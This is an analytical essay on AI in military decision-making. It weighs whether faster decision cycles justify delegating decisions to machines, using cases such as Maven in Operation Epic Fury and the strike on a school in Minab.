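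The same two organisations built tools for working with allies. The United States, NATO and the European Union use the Sky Blue Environment to coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine. Project Koravai is a shared register of weapons, training, logistics and other assistance. Coordinating aid is an easier test of a shared plan than fighting a battle, because there is usually time to correct a mistake about who will deliver which shells. Allies in combat may also have different rules of engagement, so one country's forces may be forbidden to take an action in the plan that another's are allowed to take.

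Delaporte (2026), in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, cites a report that Maven had reached all major American combat commands and NATO's allied commands by January 2026. Stanley puts the number of users at more than 50,000. If 99 per cent of them saw a change of plan, more than 500 would still be working from the old one. Replacing several displays with one removes many contradictions, but a staff would still need to know who had acknowledged the change and which recommendations predated it.

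European Command and Stanley's office are also developing AI agents to support decisions and automate processes. These agents will make a shared plan more important, because separate planning agents may assume different positions for the same units, as the review of testing practices noted.

### Central control and local initiative

AI could move decisions up to senior commanders, who can now see much more of a battle, or down to small units, which can now analyse much more by themselves. Stanley's testimony supports both possibilities. He praises Maven for giving everyone from the forward operator to the President a "single-pane-of-glass", which would make it easier for a distant superior to direct a small unit. But his office is installing Maven-linked computers with forward units, and plans portable data centres that work without an outside connection. A unit with its own computer can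 keep planning when jamming cuts it off from headquarters.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites a French Army observation that some centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". This observation comes from experience, but it concerns digital tools in general. The article argues that AI can strengthen either central or local control, and that commanders should shift between the two as an operation develops. It predicts that forces with a tradition of mission command will use AI to empower subordinates, but does not test this.

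Delaporte argues that if a small unit can question a large database in plain language and quickly get several options, it can act within the commander's intent without waiting for a distant staff. Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, would extend this local initiative to fighter crews. NATO already lets these crews take over some control tasks in air defence. They propose delegating control of operations across several domains to the crews by about 2040, with AI developing solutions that the crew can replace or veto. Verney and Vinçotte both work for Airbus, which develops combat aircraft. Like Delaporte, they present an argument and a design but no trial results.

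Software can also centralise decisions without anyone giving an order. If headquarters sets the priorities in every unit's decision aid, a launcher crew may have full authority to choose its target but will see the options in the order that headquarters prefers. Under time pressure, it will usually take the first. If the crew could adjust the ranking for local conditions, it would have more freedom in practice, but neighbouring units would find its actions harder to predict.

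The available evidence therefore shows what the technology permits, but not much about where decisions have moved. To find out, a force could record who made each decision before and after it introduced a system, how often higher headquarters changed a subordinate's choice, and how often subordinates departed from the recommended option. It should measure these both with working links and with jammed ones, because a headquarters that directs every unit well on a clear network may leave those units without a usable plan when the network fails.

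## Does a faster decision cycle justify more delegation?

A unit that jamming has cut off from headquarters may have to let its machines act alone because nobody can reach them. Advocates of delegation more often appeal to speed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The side that completes its decision cycle faster gains an advantage.
2. Machines shorten the cycle.
3. Once machines do the observing and much of the orienting, human decision is the slowest step.
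4. Opponents may remove that step from their own cycle.
5. Therefore, armed forces should delegate more decisions to machines.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if the benefit of the time saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors, which may vary from one decision to another. A force could gain from speed and still lose more through mistakes a person would have caught.

### Missile defence and cyber defence

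The argument for more delegation is most convincing when no person can decide in time. In the earlier example, a missile flying at 600 m/s left the port's officer about 13 seconds to make a judgement that takes her 75, so requiring her approval would mean not firing. A contact moving at that speed also needs little interpretation, because no rescue helicopter flies that fast.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief applies the argument first to cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection for 2028 is less than a minute. Software can now find a vulnerability and write a patch for it, but attackers may get in if the patch waits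 overnight for a human reviewer.

The article limits its claim to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence determines the result. It accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics, and treats lethal decisions as harder because their effects are final. But it also raises a dilemma about human review in general, since a reviewer who repeats the machine's work loses the time the machine saved, while one who doesn't adds little.

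Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, so the dilemma is weaker than it looks. An officer can notice that a proposed target has a football pitch beside it without searching 10,000 satellite images again. The dilemma is real only if even the shortest useful check takes longer than the time available to intervene.

### Speed and wrong orientation

Suppose software decides at once and is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, while an officer takes a minute and is wrong in 3 per cent. If a mistake does 200 units of harm on average, waiting for the officer prevents an average of 14 units per case (0.07 × 200). Delegation is then worthwhile only if the minute's delay does more than 14 units of harm. It probably does when a missile will reach a fuel terminal in 50 seconds and do 100 units of harm. When the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week, a delay does almost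 no harm, so the officer could take a day to decide.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that errors of orientation are the main danger, and that AI cannot reliably provide the orientation that strategic decisions need. In war, patterns in past data may stop holding because the opponent knows about them and reacts. Johnson accepts that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgement is precise and fairly predictable. When the information is poor and the judgement difficult, as is often the case in a crisis, a faster machine would reach the wrong action sooner.

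Johnson also doubts that a force can contain the effects by automating only tactical decisions. If a launcher shoots down a neutral country's aircraft, the error is tactical but has strategic consequences. Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex organisations. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others before people can respond. Such a system needs central control so that the response is quick, but a complex system needs local control because only people on the spot can understand an unexpected failure. A network of fast military software could be both tightly coupled and complex, in which case neither central nor local control would be safe.

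One reply is that people misread situations too. The officers of USS Vincennes themselves misidentified the airliner, and their tactical error also had strategic consequences. A fair test would compare the software with the people who would be on watch, given the same time and information. Johnson does not make this comparison, and his argument is theoretical. His claim that machines cannot help people understand the strategic environment also seems too broad now that language models can summarise hundreds of pages of reports, although their summaries still leave out much of what a commander needs.

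These replies do not show that speed brings an advantage regardless of the quality of orientation. Johnson's own criteria, the quality of the information and the predictability of the judgement, also distinguish well between decisions to delegate and decisions to keep with humans. They favour delegating the interception of a missile that radar has tracked for 30 seconds, and weigh against delegating a guess about why an enemy has moved his ships.

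### What slows the cycle

Machines have shortened some steps of the decision cycle, such as generating courses of action in the DASH experiments. Human decision may then be the slowest step, depending on the rest of the process. In both of Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's case studies, the main obstacle was access to data, which removing a human approval would not improve.

Resupply can also limit the benefit of a faster cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster artillery targeting will make units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. Suppose a battery starts with 120 rounds and receives another 120 after 12 hours. If it fires 10 an hour, it uses 240 rounds in a day. If better software lets it fire 20 an hour, it runs out after six hours and waits another six for resupply. It still fires 240 rounds in the day, though the faster cycle helps if the early rounds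 matter most.

Missile defences have a similar limit. Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress that using a multi-million-dollar missile to stop a $20,000 drone is a losing equation. A force that decides more quickly to fire these missiles will run out of them sooner.

Deciding faster does not help when the sensors miss the threat. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit an American operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the Army's unreleased report found that American and allied forces had intercepted most of the Iranian strikes but had not detected this drone. Better sensors or stronger shelters might have saved the soldiers. Witnesses told CBS News that the buildings were not fortified against drones.

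The figures for cyberattacks measure how fast attackers are, not how long human review takes. If a port needs 30 days to install a patch on all its computers and two hours of that is human review, removing the review barely helps. If installation is automatic and takes ten minutes, the same two-hour review accounts for more than nine-tenths of the delay. Human review is therefore most likely to be the bottleneck where a force has already automated everything else, as in missile defence.

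### Whether opponents remove the human

The Cipher Brief raises the possibility that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed. Attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities sooner, which is evidence of automation in cyberattacks but only weak evidence that any army has removed people from its decisions to use force. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments, but class them all as decision support.

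There is better evidence of narrow delegation. White (2026), an article by Sam White of the US Army War College, describes small Ukrainian attack drones that use onboard software to complete the last part of an attack under heavy jamming. Jamming is a reason to automate that stage even if the operator is quick, because the operator's commands may not arrive. The article also lists Aegis, Iron Dome and Phalanx (a gun that defends ships at close range) as systems that fire automatically. Crews can choose whether Aegis fires automatically, so they can withdraw that delegation.

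A force still has to prepare for an opponent who might delegate much more, but matching his delegation is only one response, and often a poor one. If enemy drones chose their own targets, the port could set out decoys, disperse its fuel or buy more interceptors without removing its own officers from any decisions. Matching the enemy's delegation makes sense where his speed leaves the port too little time to judge an incoming attack. It makes much less sense when the port is choosing what to attack, because the enemy's speed does not make a possible target, such as a warehouse, harder to examine.

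### Deception and accidental escalation

White argues that the observe-orient-decide-act loop is turning into a straight line, which he calls "predict-act". The software calculates a prediction with a confidence score and acts as soon as the score passes a preset threshold. People now set the conditions for action beforehand instead of deciding in each case whether to act.

An enemy can exploit such a system by feeding it false signals that trigger an action the enemy wants. Speed makes the deception more reliable, because the enemy knows how the system will respond and nobody pauses to question an odd-looking attack. People can be deceived too, but the same false signals may trigger the same error at forty ports running the same software at once, while forty watch officers probably would not all make the same mistake together.

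White compares the machine's pattern recognition to the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced leaders decide. A reader's comment on the article objects that Klein's account includes more than matching patterns. Experienced people also notice what is missing, imagine how an action might fail, and explain what caused the events. A system that goes straight from recognising a pattern to acting leaves no time for this kind of judgement, which Stanislav Petrov used when he doubted that a real American attack would involve only five missiles.

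White's other main fear is a chain reaction between two automated forces. He compares it to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon. Nobody could impose such a pause on two hostile armed forces, and a missile strike cannot be reversed as most of those losses were.

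In a crisis, an opponent's delegation is a poor reason to delegate too, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side's software wrongly predicts an attack once in 1,000 days, and reviewers, where a side has them, stop nine out of ten of these errors before they lead to a pre-emptive strike.

| Who reviews predictions | Chance of a mistaken strike in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.6% |
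| One side | 3.2% |
| Neither side | 5.8% |

If one side has already removed its reviewers, the risk rises from 3.2 to 5.8 per cent when the other side does the same. The calculation covers only the first mistaken strike. With no reviewers on either side, retaliation could begin before either government knew that the first strike was a mistake.

An advocate of speed could reply that White combines two kinds of prediction. Missile defences predict where an object will be in a few seconds, mostly from its motion, whereas a system that strikes first predicts what an enemy will decide. A mistaken interception near one's own coast can kill innocent people, as the loss of the Iranian airliner and the British Tornado showed, but it is less likely to look like the start of a war than a missile landing in the enemy's capital. The reply is sound, so the argument for speed still holds for close defence,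 but the danger White describes remains for pre-emption.

White would still allow delegation, but he wants commanders to demand near-certainty from the software in an ambiguous crisis and accept lower confidence in fast defensive fighting. Systems would default to defensive or standby postures when uncertain, specialist teams would try to fool them, and random audits would require staffs to reconstruct a machine's reasoning by hand.

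The confidence threshold is the weakest of these safeguards because a deceived system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, whereas a ban on firing across a border applies whatever the score. The same reader points out in the reply that the score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose long before the crisis.

### Maven's record in Operation Epic Fury

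Supporters of faster decision cycles can now cite Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli strikes. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that American staffs relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. It is a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. Several claims about Maven's speed and output are in circulation, but they are based on different measures.

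| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people did work that had taken 2,000 | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, about an Army corps in 2022 and the Iraq war in 2003 | Staff needed for targeting |
| "Upwards of 13,000 targets" struck | Stanley, to Congress in May 2026 | Targets attacked with the help of Maven and a data platform |
| Timelines cut "from days into seconds" | Stanley, in the same statement | Targeting, with no start or end point given |
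| Time cut "from weeks to hours" | Stanley, in the same statement | Synchronising targeting in the Middle East |
| Time cut from hours to several minutes | Unnamed officials, in the Los Angeles Times | Much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and that test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute the staffing figures to a 2024 analysis by their own centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The comparison spans 19 years in which communications, sensors and weapons also changed, so it does not isolate the effect of AI. A full count would also include the people who maintain the software, some of whom are Palantir employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa.

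A smaller staff also has less time for each target. If 2,000 people each worked 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they would have 24 working hours per target. Twenty people would have just over 14 minutes. The staffing figure alone does not show whether this is an improvement. It is a gain if the software does the remaining checking well, but if the software only takes over clerical work, each target gets less scrutiny.

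Stanley's office runs Maven and was asking Congress for support, so he had an interest in presenting its record favourably. His two time savings presumably describe different processes, because work that still takes hours to synchronise cannot take seconds in total. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, made a similar claim on X in March and added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. None of these statements gives the time a person spent judging each target.

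The figure of 13,000 includes every attack, whether or not the target was what the planners believed it to be. If 1 per cent were mistakes, American forces hit the wrong target 130 times. To estimate accuracy, someone would have to examine a sample of the targets afterwards and report how many were valid and how many civilians the strikes killed.

Military effect is a separate question. The officials told Bloomberg that planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. Yet in the war's opening hours Iran mounted what the Army's report on Port Shuaiba calls the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. The American strikes may have weakened that attack, but they did not prevent it. To find out how much Maven contributed, analysts would have to estimate what the same aircraft and missiles could have achieved with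 slower planning and fewer, better-chosen targets.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a broadcast by the American network NPR, cites a count by Drop Site News of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Middle East Eye reports at least 175 dead.

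The United States at first denied striking the area. Within a week, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had reached that finding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

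The main published official findings therefore come from the United Nations, whose fact-finding mission on Iran said on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says the mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The mission concluded that American forces had relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site, failed to verify it adequately and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a court needs for a conviction, but the duty to verify is well established. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it as doing everything feasible to confirm that a target is military, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is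 not.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a series of smaller failures. Years earlier, American intelligence had classified the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification then went into Maven with those of other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

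Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 had wanted to keep the programme. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the mistake.

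The evidence about AI's role is weaker than the evidence about the stale data. The officials said that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If so, they showed automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Palantir's spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying their deficiencies, and that there was no evidence that the software was at fault. Both accounts could be correct, because the software may have worked as specified while its users expected it to do more.

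The public record does not establish whether an AI model ranked the school above other sites or Maven only stored and displayed a classification that people had made. It also does not establish who approved the strike, how long they examined it, or whether they would have noticed the error without Maven. The school was misclassified before Maven played a part in the strike, so the available evidence does not support the claim that AI mistook it for a military base. The evidence does suggest that a faster process let an old mistake lead to an attack without anyone catching it.

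The strike also bears on the value of speed, because the school was a fixed building that anyone could have checked in the years before the war. The urgency came from a demand for an overwhelming first assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Surprise may justify launching many missiles at once, but it does not require staffs to choose all the targets at the last minute. A planner who lacked time to confirm that the building was still military could have left it off the first day's list.

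Software might have helped prevent the strike if staffs had used its speed to check targets. After the attack, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies, a claim that needs independent testing. But checking every target's classification, even one that is ten years old, against recent images is tedious work that a machine can do overnight. A person can then look closely at the sites that have changed.

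### Decisions that the argument covers

Speed is a good reason to delegate a decision when there is too little time for a useful human check, the information is reliable, and people have already limited the harm a mistake could do.

| Decision | Does speed justify delegating it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a fast missile on its way to the port | Yes, within preset limits | Waiting for approval means not firing |
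| Disconnecting an infected office computer | Yes | The attack may spread in minutes, and staff can reconnect the computer |
| Installing a patch on the hospital's equipment | Only after tests and with a way to undo it | A faulty patch could harm patients |
| Firing at a slow, unidentified aircraft | Usually not | It may be harmless, and there is often time to look |
| Striking a fixed building | No | A delay costs little, and the intelligence may be old |
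| Striking first because software predicts an attack | No | The prediction concerns an enemy's intentions, and a mistake could start a war |

It is harder to judge whether delegation is justified against a mobile missile launcher. Suppose the launcher will drive away in ten minutes, and an officer needs four minutes to confirm that it is a launcher and that no civilians are near it. If finding it, preparing the order and reaching it with a weapon take another nine minutes, the attack comes three minutes too late. Delegating the decision would remove the officer's four minutes and bring the total down to nine, but software that cut the other work from nine minutes to five would achieve the same total with the officer's check included.
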